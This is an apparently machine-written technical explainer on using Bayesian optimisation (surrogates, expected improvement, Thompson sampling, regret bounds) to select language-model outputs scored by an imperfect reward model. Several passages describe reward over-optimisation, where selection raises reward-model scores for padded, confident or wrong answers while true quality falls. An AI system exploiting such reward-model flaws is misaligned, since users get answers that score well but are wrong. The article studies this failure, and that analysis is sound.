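# Bayesian optimisation for choosing model outputs and model variants under an imperfect reward model

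## What is being searched, and what can the reward model get wrong?

Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the highest value of a function when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. These methods keep a statistical model of the function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every point they could measure, and use both to choose the next point. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, traces their use in engineering design back to the 1960s; machine-learning researchers later used them to tune the settings of neural networks. With language models, the candidates are pieces of text or whole versions of a model, and the value to maximise is a quality score, usually from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how good an output is. Reward models make mistakes, so a method that is good at finding high scores may also be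 good at finding outputs whose scores are too high.

### One prompt, several drafts

Suppose a user sends a language model an arithmetic word problem. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. Because the draws are random, a second run usually gives a different answer. Eight runs might give five correct answers, two answers with arithmetic errors and one based on a misreading of the problem, and the user wants to see only one of them.

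Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to choose an output. The system generates N drafts independently from the reference model, which is the language model before any selection or tuning by the reward model. It then scores each draft yᵢ for the prompt x with the reward model r̂ and returns the draft with the highest score r̂(x, yᵢ). The procedure needs nothing from the language model except samples, so it suits a company that uses someone else's model through a paid interface and cannot change its weights. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to improve a third-party in-car assistant.

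Each extra draft helps less than the one before. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) convert each score into a rank, the share of fresh drafts for the same prompt that would score lower. If no two drafts tie, a random draft's rank is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of N drafts has an average rank of N/(N+1). That is 0.5 for one draft, 0.8 for four, 0.94 for sixteen and 0.985 for sixty-four. These ranks are based on the reward model's scores, so they measure how well the search is going, not whether the winning draft solves the problem.

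### How human choices become a score

Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct at the time but also longer and more cautious. The recorded choice does not show which of those properties mattered to the person, and the reward model has to infer which properties people value from thousands of such choices.

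The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It treats each output as having a hidden reward r, and gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit r̂, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair they minimise

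loss = −log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)).

A pair adds about 0.13 to the loss if r̂ scores the preferred output two points above the other, and about 2.13 if r̂ scores it two points below. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which has the same main title as the survey, reports that the reward-model data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, had 33,000 prompts.

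The formula uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding five to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities, so comparing a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 1 on another doesn't show which answer is better. Jacobson and colleagues therefore work with ranks.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions about people's preferences that the model also relies on: preferences are transitive, they are determined by a single number for each output, only the difference between two outputs' numbers matters, and choices are independent across pairs and don't depend on who is choosing. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. If half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, a single score falls somewhere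 in between and may suit neither half.

### Where the score and the quality differ

The true reward, r*, is how good an output is by the standard that matters. Nobody observes it directly, so experimenters use a stand-in, the gold reward, which is either a larger reward model or a correctness check such as comparing a final answer with the known solution. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that expected true reward may have no clear meaning in many practical settings, and they judge methods by win rate, how often one output beats another in a comparison. Whether the standard is r* or win rate, the reward model's score r̂ can depart from it.

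The departures are partly systematic. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard. For each grade-school maths problem in a set, they prepared a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). A sound reward model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded, but none of the five did. An older model favoured padding. It usually ranked padded correct answers above wrong ones, but did no better than chance when the correct answers were concise. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, had the opposite fault and could score a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

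Stated doubt also lowered scores. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated without a hedge. Other errors involved agreement with the user's opinion, the order of the answer options, and resemblance to the writing style of particular language models. Removing one direction from the reward model's internal activations reduced the effects of length, hedging and order, but the effects of agreement and style were harder to reduce this way.

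These tests deliberately plant a feature in the text. They show that good current reward models make these errors, but not how often the errors decide between drafts that a language model writes on its own. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, so some of the sensitivity to length is legitimate. Because the errors consistently favour certain features, any search for high scores will lean towards outputs that r̂ overrates. With enough selection, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, as Schweisthal and colleagues observed on maths problems.

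### The surrogate

Bayesian optimisation adds another model, the surrogate, which newcomers easily confuse with the reward model. Liu and colleagues even call the reward model a surrogate, since it stands in for what people really want. In Bayesian optimisation, the surrogate is the search method's own statistical model of whatever quantity it is measuring. The surrogate's posterior is a probability distribution over the functions that could have produced the measurements so far, and it gives a prediction and an uncertainty for each candidate.

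Suppose the surrogate predicts the reward model's score, r̂. Before the reward model scores a draft, the surrogate might predict 0.6, give or take 0.4. The reward model then returns 0.9. If it always returns the same number for the same text, the surrogate's uncertainty about that draft's score drops to zero. Frazier explains that, with noise-free measurements, the interval around the prediction has no width at points already measured and widens with distance from them. The draft may still contain a wrong answer, and the score adds no information about the gap between r̂ and r*. A surrogate fitted only to r̂'s scores measures uncertainty about what the reward model will return, not about whether the output is good.

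Uncertainty is usually split into noise and epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove. Running the reward model on more drafts reduces uncertainty about r̂, but reducing uncertainty about r* requires evidence from outside r̂, such as new human comparisons or a check of the answers.

### Three situations

In the simplest arrangement, the search queries a fixed reward model, r̂. It submits a candidate, receives a score, updates the surrogate and chooses the next candidate. The aim is to use few queries to find the candidate that r̂ scores highest, whatever the reason for that score.

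A search can instead query human raters. It selects two outputs, a person says which is better, and the answer updates the reward model. The reward model and the surrogate can then be the same posterior over possible reward functions, which narrows as answers come in. Its uncertainty is about what people prefer, which is much closer to r* but still not the same, since raters can overlook a subtle mistake. Liu and colleagues stress that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, so someone has to decide whether the target is the average preference, a subgroup's or one user's.

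In the remaining situation, a user is waiting and a deployed system must choose an output now, with no further feedback before the choice counts. Trying an uncertain draft to learn about it has no value for this decision, because there is no later step that could use what was learned. Uncertainty can still be a reason for caution. Schweisthal and colleagues, for instance, use logged data to set the number of drafts in advance, and go back to a single draft when they cannot show with confidence that a larger number improves the true downstream reward.

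One product can go through all of these stages. Its developers pay raters for comparisons, then use the fitted reward model to search over prompts or model variants. The finished system then picks answers for users. A method that suits one stage can be wrong for the next, mainly because the stages differ in what can be learned from each try.

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, by Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, defines exploration as sampling where uncertainty is high and exploitation as sampling where an improvement on the best result so far looks likely. An acquisition rule, the formula that picks the next candidate, balances the two. Exploration can be useful while a search is querying a reward model or human raters, because the results can improve later choices, but it has no such benefit in the final choice.

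KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from the reference model. Each output that the selection returns has a ratio of its probability after selection to its probability under the reference model, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. With no selection it is zero. If a procedure kept only a quarter of what the reference model produces and made each of those outputs four times as likely, the divergence would be log 4, or about 1.39. Developers who train a language model against r̂ commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the tuned model near its starting point, because few human comparisons constrain r̂'s scores far outside the range of outputs it learned from.

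### When a surrogate is worth its cost

If all the drafts already exist and scoring them takes little compute, the system can score every draft and pick the highest, so it doesn't need a surrogate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which orders every pair of outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-N, whichever language model generates the drafts. If the reward model orders them wrongly, a surrogate fitted to the same scores won't correct the order.

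Things change when generation is expensive. Jacobson and colleagues consider a system that draws one batch of drafts and then decides whether to draw another, given the cost of the drafts and the time the user has to wait. If the best draft so far has rank u, the expected gain in rank from N more drafts is

(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1))/(N+1).

At u = 0.8, four more drafts raise the expected rank by about 0.066. At u = 0.95, they raise it by only about 0.005, so stopping is probably sensible. This calculation requires a prediction about drafts that do not exist yet, which is part of what a surrogate supplies. But it can only help decide whether to continue, because fresh drafts from the same model and prompt are interchangeable until someone generates them. To direct the search, a surrogate needs candidates that differ in some way that is known before they are evaluated, such as the wording of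 the prompt, the settings of the model, or a numerical description of an existing text.

Bayesian optimisation is most useful when scoring is slow or expensive. Human judgements take money and patience, and testing a model variant may mean training it and then running it on a long set of tasks. Frazier's account of where Bayesian optimisation fits covers evaluations that take minutes or hours, a limit of typically a few hundred evaluations, and questions to a human subject who will tolerate only a limited number. When a search can score only forty of ten thousand candidates, predictions for the other 9,960 are useful.

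A surrogate also helps when scores are noisy. If raters disagree, or an automatic judge gives different marks on different runs, the highest single score often belongs to a draft that was lucky. A surrogate can discount that score by pooling evidence from similar candidates, because noise averages out. This doesn't correct a reward model that consistently overrates confident wrong answers, since repeated scoring gives the same inflated result.

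Even when a surrogate is justified, text is hard to search with Bayesian optimisation. Frazier says the method works best on continuous problems with fewer than twenty dimensions, where nearby points have similar values. Liu and colleagues report that a language model such as LLaMA 7B represents a prompt and its response internally in 4,096 dimensions.

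## How does Bayesian optimisation decide which candidate to try next?

Bayesian optimisation runs the same loop whether the candidates are drafts, prompts or whole models. As Frazier describes it, the search starts by scoring a few candidates, often picked at random, and fits the surrogate to those scores. Each round, it computes the acquisition rule for every candidate, scores the candidate with the highest value, and refits the surrogate with the new score included. When the budget runs out, the search returns either the candidate with the best score or the one with the best prediction, which can differ when scores are noisy.

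Suppose an automatic judge gives drafts marks that mostly fall between 0 and 1. Its marks for the same draft vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each run costs money. The goal is to find the draft with the highest f, the judge's average mark. The judge has marked draft A four times, and the surrogate predicts an f of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The judge has never marked draft C, which solves the problem in a different way, and the surrogate predicts 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The two predictions are independent normal distributions, so a mark for one draft doesn't change the prediction for the other. The surrogate's standard deviations measure uncertainty about the judge's average mark and don't account for the possibility that the judge is wrong.

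### The Gaussian process surrogate

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For any finite list of candidates, it gives their values a joint normal distribution, with a mean for each candidate and a covariance for each pair. The covariances come from the kernel, k(c, c′), which measures how similar two candidates are. If k(c, c′) is large, a better-than-expected score for c raises the prediction for c′.

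After some scores have come in, the predicted mean m and variance s² for any candidate c are

m(c) = m₀ + k(c)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (v − m₀)

s²(c) = k(c, c) − k(c)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(c).

Here m₀ is the prediction before any scores, v is the list of scores, and τ is the standard deviation of the noise. The vector k(c) holds the kernel values between c and each scored candidate, the matrix K holds the kernel values among the scored candidates, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is m₀ plus a weighted sum of the differences v − m₀, with weights that depend on how closely each scored candidate resembles c. The variance is its value before any scores minus the part explained by the scores.

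With a single score, the matrices are just single numbers. Suppose the judge gives C a score of 0.90, which is 0.30 above the predicted 0.60. C's variance was 0.30² = 0.09 and the noise variance is 0.10² = 0.01, so the difference gets a weight of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. The prediction rises to 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.87. The variance falls to 0.09 − 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095.

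The kernel matters once there are similar drafts. Suppose draft D starts with the same prediction as C, a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and the kernel gives the two a correlation of 0.8. C's mark of 0.90 then moves D's prediction to about 0.82 and cuts its standard deviation to about 0.20, although the judge has never marked D. If the correlation were only 0.1, D's prediction would move to 0.63 and its standard deviation would hardly change. These predictions are useful only if drafts with a high correlation under the kernel get similar marks.

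The formula for the mean includes the scores v, but the formula for the variance does not. If the judge had scored C at 0.10 instead of 0.90, the prediction would have dropped to 0.15, but the standard deviation would still have been 0.095. With the kernel and noise level fixed, a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on which candidates the search has scored, not on how wrong its predictions were.

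A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(c, c′) = α exp(−distance(c, c′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where α is the variance before any scores and the lengthscale ℓ determines how far similarity reaches. Two candidates about two-thirds of a lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.8, and at a little over two lengthscales it is down to 0.1. This kernel implies a very smooth function. The Matérn kernel has an extra setting that allows rougher ones, and a linear kernel assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the candidate's features.

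The search has to set α, ℓ and the noise level, usually from the same few scores. Frazier describes three ways to do this. The first is to take the values that make the observed scores most probable. The second adds a prior on the settings, which helps when the first gives unreasonable values. The third averages predictions over many plausible settings. Averaging takes more computation, but the predictions then account for uncertainty about the kernel, while using a single best-fitting value leaves out that uncertainty.

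### Greedy choice, expected improvement and upper confidence bounds

A greedy search picks A, the candidate with the highest predicted mean. It would keep picking A as long as A's prediction stayed above 0.60, and the judge would never mark C. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how this goes wrong with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Every option starts with an estimated success rate of 50%. If the search tries the worst option first and it succeeds twice, its estimate rises to 75%. More tries bring that estimate down towards 70%, but the other two options are still at 50%, so the search keeps choosing the worst of the three.

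Expected improvement comes from a thought experiment about the last step of a search. Suppose one evaluation remains and the search must return a candidate that it has scored. If the value to beat is b, scoring c gains f(c) − b when f(c) is higher and nothing otherwise. The average gain is

EI(c) = E[max(f(c) − b, 0)] = Δ Φ(Δ/s(c)) + s(c) φ(Δ/s(c)), with Δ = m(c) − b,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Frazier credits the rule to Močkus in 1975 and its popularity to a 1998 paper by Jones and colleagues.

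Take b = 0.80, the highest prediction so far. A has a 50% chance of beating b, but by only about 0.04 on average when it does, so its expected improvement is about 0.020. C has only a 25% chance, but it beats b by about 0.18 on average when it does, so its expected improvement is about 0.045. The rule therefore picks C. An older rule, probability of improvement, counts only the chance of beating b, so it would pick A.

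The formula wrongly treats a noisy judge's scores as exact. Another score for A would shift its prediction by only about 0.02, and A would stay ahead of C whatever the score was, so the decision would not change. The knowledge gradient, another rule that Frazier covers, accounts for this by measuring how much one more score is expected to raise the highest predicted mean. The expected rise is practically zero for A and about 0.040 for C. Both rules are optimal only when one evaluation is left. Planning several evaluations ahead is possible in principle, but Frazier finds that the approximation error and extra computation often outweigh the benefit.

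An upper confidence bound rule adds an uncertainty bonus to the prediction and picks the candidate with the highest total:

U(c) = m(c) + √β · s(c).

With √β = 1, A gets 0.85 and C gets 0.90, so the rule picks C. For any √β below 0.8, it picks A. Adding a bonus like this is called optimism. It favours candidates with a high upper bound because each is either good, in which case the search gains, or bad, in which case the next score will lower its bound. Subtracting the bonus instead gives a lower confidence bound, which suits cautious choices.

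*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) derives how large the bonus should be to guarantee good results. For K candidates, it sets β in round t to 2 log(K t² π²/(6δ)), where δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.1, the bonus starts at about 4.4 standard deviations and reaches about 6.9 by the thousandth round. This was too much exploration in the paper's simulations, where dividing β by five gave better results.

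Their comparison doesn't show a clear winner among the rules. On temperature readings from 46 sensors, upper confidence bounds and expected improvement did about equally well and clearly beat the alternatives. On simulated functions and on traffic data, probability of improvement did just as well as those two.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by randomising instead of adding a bonus. At each step the search draws one function g at random from the surrogate's posterior and scores the candidate that is best under g:

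draw g from the posterior, then choose the c that maximises g(c).

William R. Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for dividing experimental effort between two treatments in a clinical trial. Russo and colleagues report that academics largely ignored it for decades, until two influential studies showed that it worked well in practice.

For the two drafts, drawing g means drawing one number from each prediction. One round might give 0.78 for A and 0.71 for C, so the search scores A. The next might give 0.82 and 0.95, so it scores C. The difference between the draws, C minus A, is normal with a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.304. The search scores C when this difference is above zero, which happens in about 26% of rounds until new marks change the predictions.

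That 26% is also the probability that C really has the higher average mark, given the data and the surrogate. Given the scores so far, the unknown f has the posterior as its distribution, and g is a draw from the same posterior. Anything true of f with a certain probability is therefore true of g with the same probability, including the statement "C is the best candidate". In symbols,

P(choose c | data) = P(c maximises g | data) = P(c maximises f | data).

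The search therefore tries each candidate in proportion to its chance of being the best. Russo and colleagues compare an option that succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, one that succeeded in 400 of 1,000, and one that succeeded in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling picks them about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. A greedy search that occasionally explores at random would give the second option, which has almost no chance of being the best, as many exploratory tries as the barely tested third.

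The method must draw a value for each draft's average mark, not for a single noisy mark. Suppose the judge has marked two drafts so many times that their averages are known to be 0.80 and 0.70. Drawing the averages would pick the better draft every time, but drawing simulated marks, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.10, would keep picking the worse draft about 24% of the time, however much data came in.

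The table shows the example after the judge marks C at 0.90. The value to beat for expected improvement rises to 0.87, which is C's new prediction.

| Rule | A before | C before | A after | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (predicted mean) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.965 |
| Expected improvement | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.038 |
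| Thompson sampling (chance of choosing) | 74% | 26% | 26% | 74% |

If C had received a bad mark of 0.50, its prediction would have dropped to 0.51, and Thompson sampling would have chosen it again in only about 0.3% of rounds.

When candidates resemble each other, the search must draw their values together as one function. Suppose C has a near-copy, C′, that would get almost the same average mark. If the search drew the two values separately, the pair would get two chances to beat A. The search would then pick one or the other about 44% of the time, although the chance that either is really better than A is still about 26%. Language models produce many near-copies, so separate draws would spend much of the budget on whichever idea appeared most often.

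Joint draws are easy with a Gaussian process but harder with a neural network, because its exact posterior can't be computed. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example where separate predictions are useless. All options but one pay out on a coin flip each time, and the remaining option either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. Every option has a 50% chance of paying on any single try, so separate predictions can't show which option is worth testing. Joint predictions for two tries in a row can identify the unusual option, because it gives the same result both times. In the paper's experiments, networks with better joint predictions also made better decisions. A small add-on network that estimates uncertainty matched large groups of separately trained networks with a tiny fraction of the computation.

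### What the regret guarantees say

Regret is the reward that a search loses by not having chosen the best candidate every time. If c* is the best candidate and the search picks cₜ in round t, the total after T rounds is

R_T = Σₜ [f(c*) − f(cₜ)].

If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The best candidate tried so far is at least as good as the average one, so its value converges to the maximum of f.

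For upper confidence bounds with the bonus given earlier, Srinivas and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ √(C · T · β_T · γ_T) for every T,

where C depends only on the noise and γ_T is the most that any T scores could reveal about f, measured as a reduction in entropy. The proof first shows that, with the stated probability, every f(c) stays within √β standard deviations of its prediction throughout the search. When that holds, the chosen candidate's upper bound is at least as high as c*'s upper bound, which is at least f(c*). The loss in a round therefore can't exceed the width of the chosen candidate's interval, 2√β · s(cₜ). A wide interval means that the score will be informative, and only γ_T worth of information is available in total, so the search can't keep making large mistakes.

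How fast γ_T grows depends on the kernel. For a linear kernel with d features it grows like d log T, and for the squared exponential kernel it grows at most like (log T)^(d+1). With twenty dimensions and a thousand rounds, (log T)^(d+1) is about 4 × 10¹⁷, so for high-dimensional descriptions of text, a guarantee based on this bound is not useful for a search of realistic length.

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, prove similar results for Thompson sampling. Given the data, the chosen candidate cₜ and the best candidate c* have the same distribution, for the reason given above. Any upper bound U computed from the data therefore has the same average at cₜ as at c*, and the expected loss in a round splits into two parts:

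E[f(c*) − f(cₜ)] = E[U(cₜ) − f(cₜ)] + E[f(c*) − U(c*)].

The first part is the width of the bound at the chosen candidate, and the second is small if U really is an upper bound. Thompson sampling never computes U, so the equation holds for every possible U, including the best one. Thompson sampling therefore has the benefit of well-designed bounds without anyone having to design them, which helps when good bounds are hard to find.

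With K candidates and scores between 0 and 1, their bound on expected regret is

2 min(K, T) + 4√(KT(2 + 6 log T)).

For ten candidates, this bound exceeds T, the worst possible loss, until about 9,100 rounds. It implies that the loss per round eventually falls, but doesn't guarantee that a search with forty scores will do well. The evidence for short searches comes from simulations. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations, Thompson sampling beat several upper confidence bound rules.

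These guarantees depend on assumptions about the surrogate. In the main theorems of Srinivas and colleagues, f is a random draw from the same Gaussian process that the search uses as its prior, and the noise is normal with a known variance. They also prove a version for a fixed f, which requires a limit on how rough f is, as measured by the kernel, and a larger bonus. Russo and Van Roy average regret over the prior, so a search can do much worse on a particular f that is unlikely under the prior, and the guarantee may not hold at all if the surrogate is misspecified. Some structure in f is essential, because no method can do better than chance if f is 1 at a single unknown point on a line and 0 everywhere else.

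Regret is also measured against f, so when f is the reward model's score, a search with no regret may still settle on outputs that the reward model overrates.

### Scoring several candidates at once

A search often has several copies of the judge, or several machines that can each train a model variant. Expected improvement and upper confidence bounds are deterministic, so given the same data they choose the same candidate for every machine unless someone adds a rule to spread the choices out. Thompson sampling makes a separate random draw for each machine, so its choices can differ. With four machines and the original predictions, upper confidence bounds would choose C all four times, while Thompson sampling would choose both A and C at least once about 69% of the time. With hundreds of plausible candidates, Thompson sampling's choices would spread out much further.

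Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, studied how much the search loses by choosing before all the results are in. They measured simple regret, the gap between the best possible value and the best value found. For n evaluations in sequence, their bound on expected regret is proportional to √(log n · Ψₙ/n), where Ψₙ is the same kind of information limit as γ_T. With M machines, the bound grows by a factor of √ξ, where ξ reflects how much the unfinished evaluations could still reveal. A preliminary round of somewhat more than M evaluations keeps ξ below a constant. After that, n parallel evaluations are almost as good as n in sequence, and they finish much sooner. Adding an explicit diversity rule gave similar or slightly worse results on many of their test problems.

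The machines can work in batches, waiting for the slowest to finish, or each can start a new evaluation as soon as it is free. Waiting provides more complete information for each choice but leaves the faster machines idle. *Asynchronous ε-Greedy Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) notes that when evaluation times vary, a search that doesn't wait completes more evaluations in the same period. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that, under a time limit, the extra evaluations outweigh the less complete information, assuming that evaluation time is unrelated to f. That assumption may fail for text, since a judge takes longer to process long drafts and may also give them higher marks.

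### When the surrogate is too sure

All of these rules use the surrogate's standard deviations, so exploration can end too early if those are too small. Suppose the surrogate gave C's prediction of 0.60 a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.30. Mean plus one standard deviation would then be 0.85 for A and 0.70 for C, so that rule would choose A. C's expected improvement would fall from 0.045 to about 0.001, well below A's 0.020. Thompson sampling would pick C in about 4% of rounds instead of 26%. If C's average mark is really 0.87, the search could use most of its budget on A before correcting its prediction for C, which A's scores would not change.

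This can happen when a fit to a few early scores gives a lengthscale that is too long or a noise level that is too low. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) illustrates the problem with a function that has two equally high peaks. A search that uses probability of improvement can settle on one peak early and neglect the other. The paper's remedy, tempering, gives each score less weight when the surrogate updates. Halving the weight of C's mark of 0.90 has the same effect as doubling its noise variance, and changes the prediction from 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.095 to about 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Tempering restored exploration in the two-peak example, but that function is one-dimensional and was chosen to show the fault, so it is weak evidence about how often the fault occurs.

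A surrogate is well calibrated if its 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time, but better calibration does not always improve the search. *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes an improvement as the obvious expectation and examines whether recalibrating a surrogate really helps to find the maximum. In *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the best-calibrated surrogates, including every Gaussian process in the comparison, were the weakest at finding good candidates on benchmarks that used numerical descriptions of molecules. Exploration based on uncertainty helped on some benchmarks and not on others, and greedy choice was the most reliable single default. The best surrogates did better mainly because their predicted means, learned partly from related data, were more accurate. A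 search over language-model outputs may well behave the same way, in which case a better numerical description of the text would help more than a more sophisticated acquisition rule.

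## How can the search be carried out over pieces of text?

In each round, Bayesian optimisation needs the candidate with the highest value under the acquisition rule. If the candidates are two drafts, the search can compute both values and compare them. For a numerical setting such as a learning rate, it can follow the slope of the acquisition rule uphill. Neither method works when the candidates are all possible texts. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, give the example of proteins, which can be written as strings of amino acids. With 20 amino acids to choose from, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100. A language model chooses from a far larger vocabulary at every step, so no search can go through all its possible answers. The search also has no slope to follow, because words are discrete and there are no intermediate values between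 them.

The simplest way round this is to have a language model write a pool of texts first, say 1,000, and run ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the pool. Menet and colleagues used this as a baseline. It found the good texts in the pool efficiently but could not find any outside it. If the model writes an excellent answer once in 100,000 attempts, a pool of 1,000 contains one only about 1% of the time. To do better, a search has to influence which texts the model writes.

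### Searching a continuous space and decoding from it

One option is to search over something continuous that determines the text. Language models represent each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and they can process a list that doesn't correspond to any real token. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Reasoning*, use this to steer a model's answer from its first position. They take the embedding z of the most probable first token and add random noise to it:

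x = z + σε,

where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the change. The model then continues from x and always picks the most probable next token. Each x therefore leads to exactly one text, and scoring the text gives a score for x. The search fits a Gaussian process to the vectors and scores so far, and chooses the next vector by expected improvement.

The embedding vectors each have from 768 to 8,192 or more numbers, which is too many for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Zhu and colleagues therefore search a smaller space and use a random matrix to map each point back to a full embedding. This works if only a few directions in the larger space affect the score much. Accuracy generally rose as the smaller space grew to about 50 dimensions, then levelled off.

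The language model that writes the candidate answers also scores them. It reads a batch of candidates and writes its own answer, then each candidate gets 1 if it agrees with that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The search adds a fluency term to this agreement score, the sum of the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens. As the formula stands, the two parts are on very different scales. A 200-token answer with a typical probability of 0.95 per token has a fluency term of about −10, so differences in length or fluency could easily outweigh the agreement score.

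Zhu and colleagues tested Soft Reasoning on three sets of maths problems and one set of commonsense questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.4% with Soft Reasoning and no worked examples in the prompt. The best baseline, which starts one answer from each of the most probable first tokens, scored 73.9%, and a majority vote over sampled answers scored 73.6% at its best temperature. With eight worked examples, Soft Reasoning scored 84.3%, compared with 80.7% for RAP, a tree search that took about seven times as long on average across the four sets. The gains were smaller on harder problems and on commonsense questions, where RAP did slightly better with one of the models.

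Bayesian optimisation may account for only part of this gain. On GSM8K without worked examples, the search stopped after one round for 65% of the problems and needed a fourth round for only 0.8%, so the surrogate usually had little data to learn from. When Zhu and colleagues removed the verifier's verdict from the score, accuracy fell only to 76.8%, still above every baseline. The acquisition rule made some difference on GSM8K, where accuracy was 74.6% with probability of improvement and between 75.6% and 77.9% with upper confidence bounds, but almost none on the harder maths set.

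The scorer also limited accuracy. At least one generated answer was correct for 91.8% of the GSM8K problems, but the method returned a correct answer for only 79.4%, so on about one problem in eight the search found a correct answer but did not choose it. The verifier judged answers correctly 87.6% of the time on GSM8K and 78.2% on the harder set.

The steering is coarse. Changing the first two embeddings instead of one lowered accuracy to 75.0%, and changing the first twenty lowered it to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.0% achieved with an ordinary prompt. The method also needs access to the model's input embeddings, so a company that can only send text to a paid interface could not use it, even though Zhu and colleagues describe it as working without access to the model's parameters.

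A continuous description of text helps only if texts with similar descriptions get similar scores. In *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization*, Agarwal, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2025) observe that easy and hard tasks need different search strategies, and that predicting a task's difficulty is often impractical. Their method, BOPRO, uses Bayesian optimisation to balance exploration and exploitation during the search. It beat all baselines by at least ten points on a word-search task. On a molecule-design task, it found better candidates and produced 17% fewer invalid ones.

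When the candidates were programs, BOPRO did worse than a simpler method that prompts the model with the best solutions so far. Agarwal and colleagues think the likely reason is that the embedding models, which turn code into numbers, give nearly the same numbers to programs that differ by only a few characters. Suppose the right program tests whether a number is less than ten and a wrong one tests whether it is at most ten. Their embeddings might have a correlation of 0.99 under the kernel. After an exact score for the wrong program, the surrogate's standard deviation for the right one would drop to about 14% of its starting value. The surrogate would then predict that the right program was almost certain to fail, so the search wouldn't test it.

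### Training the language model to make the draws

Thompson sampling picks each candidate with the probability that it is the best one, and a language model already generates each text with some probability. In their method, ToSFiT, Menet and colleagues train the language model until its probability of generating a text is close to the probability that the text is the best. Generating a text then amounts to making a Thompson draw, without having to maximise anything over all possible texts.

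To train the model, they need a target that they can compute from the texts it generates. They use one that O'Donoghue and Lattimore introduced in 2021. If π(c) is the probability that the model writes text c, training tries to maximise

V(π) = average over texts c from π of [m(c) + √(−2 ln π(c)) · s(c)],

where m(c) and s(c) are the surrogate's prediction and standard deviation. This resembles an upper confidence bound, but the bonus depends on how often the model writes the text. A text that the model writes half the time gets a bonus of about 1.2 standard deviations, and a one-in-a-million text gets about 5.3. If the model concentrates on one text, that text's bonus shrinks, and uncertain texts that it rarely writes become more attractive.

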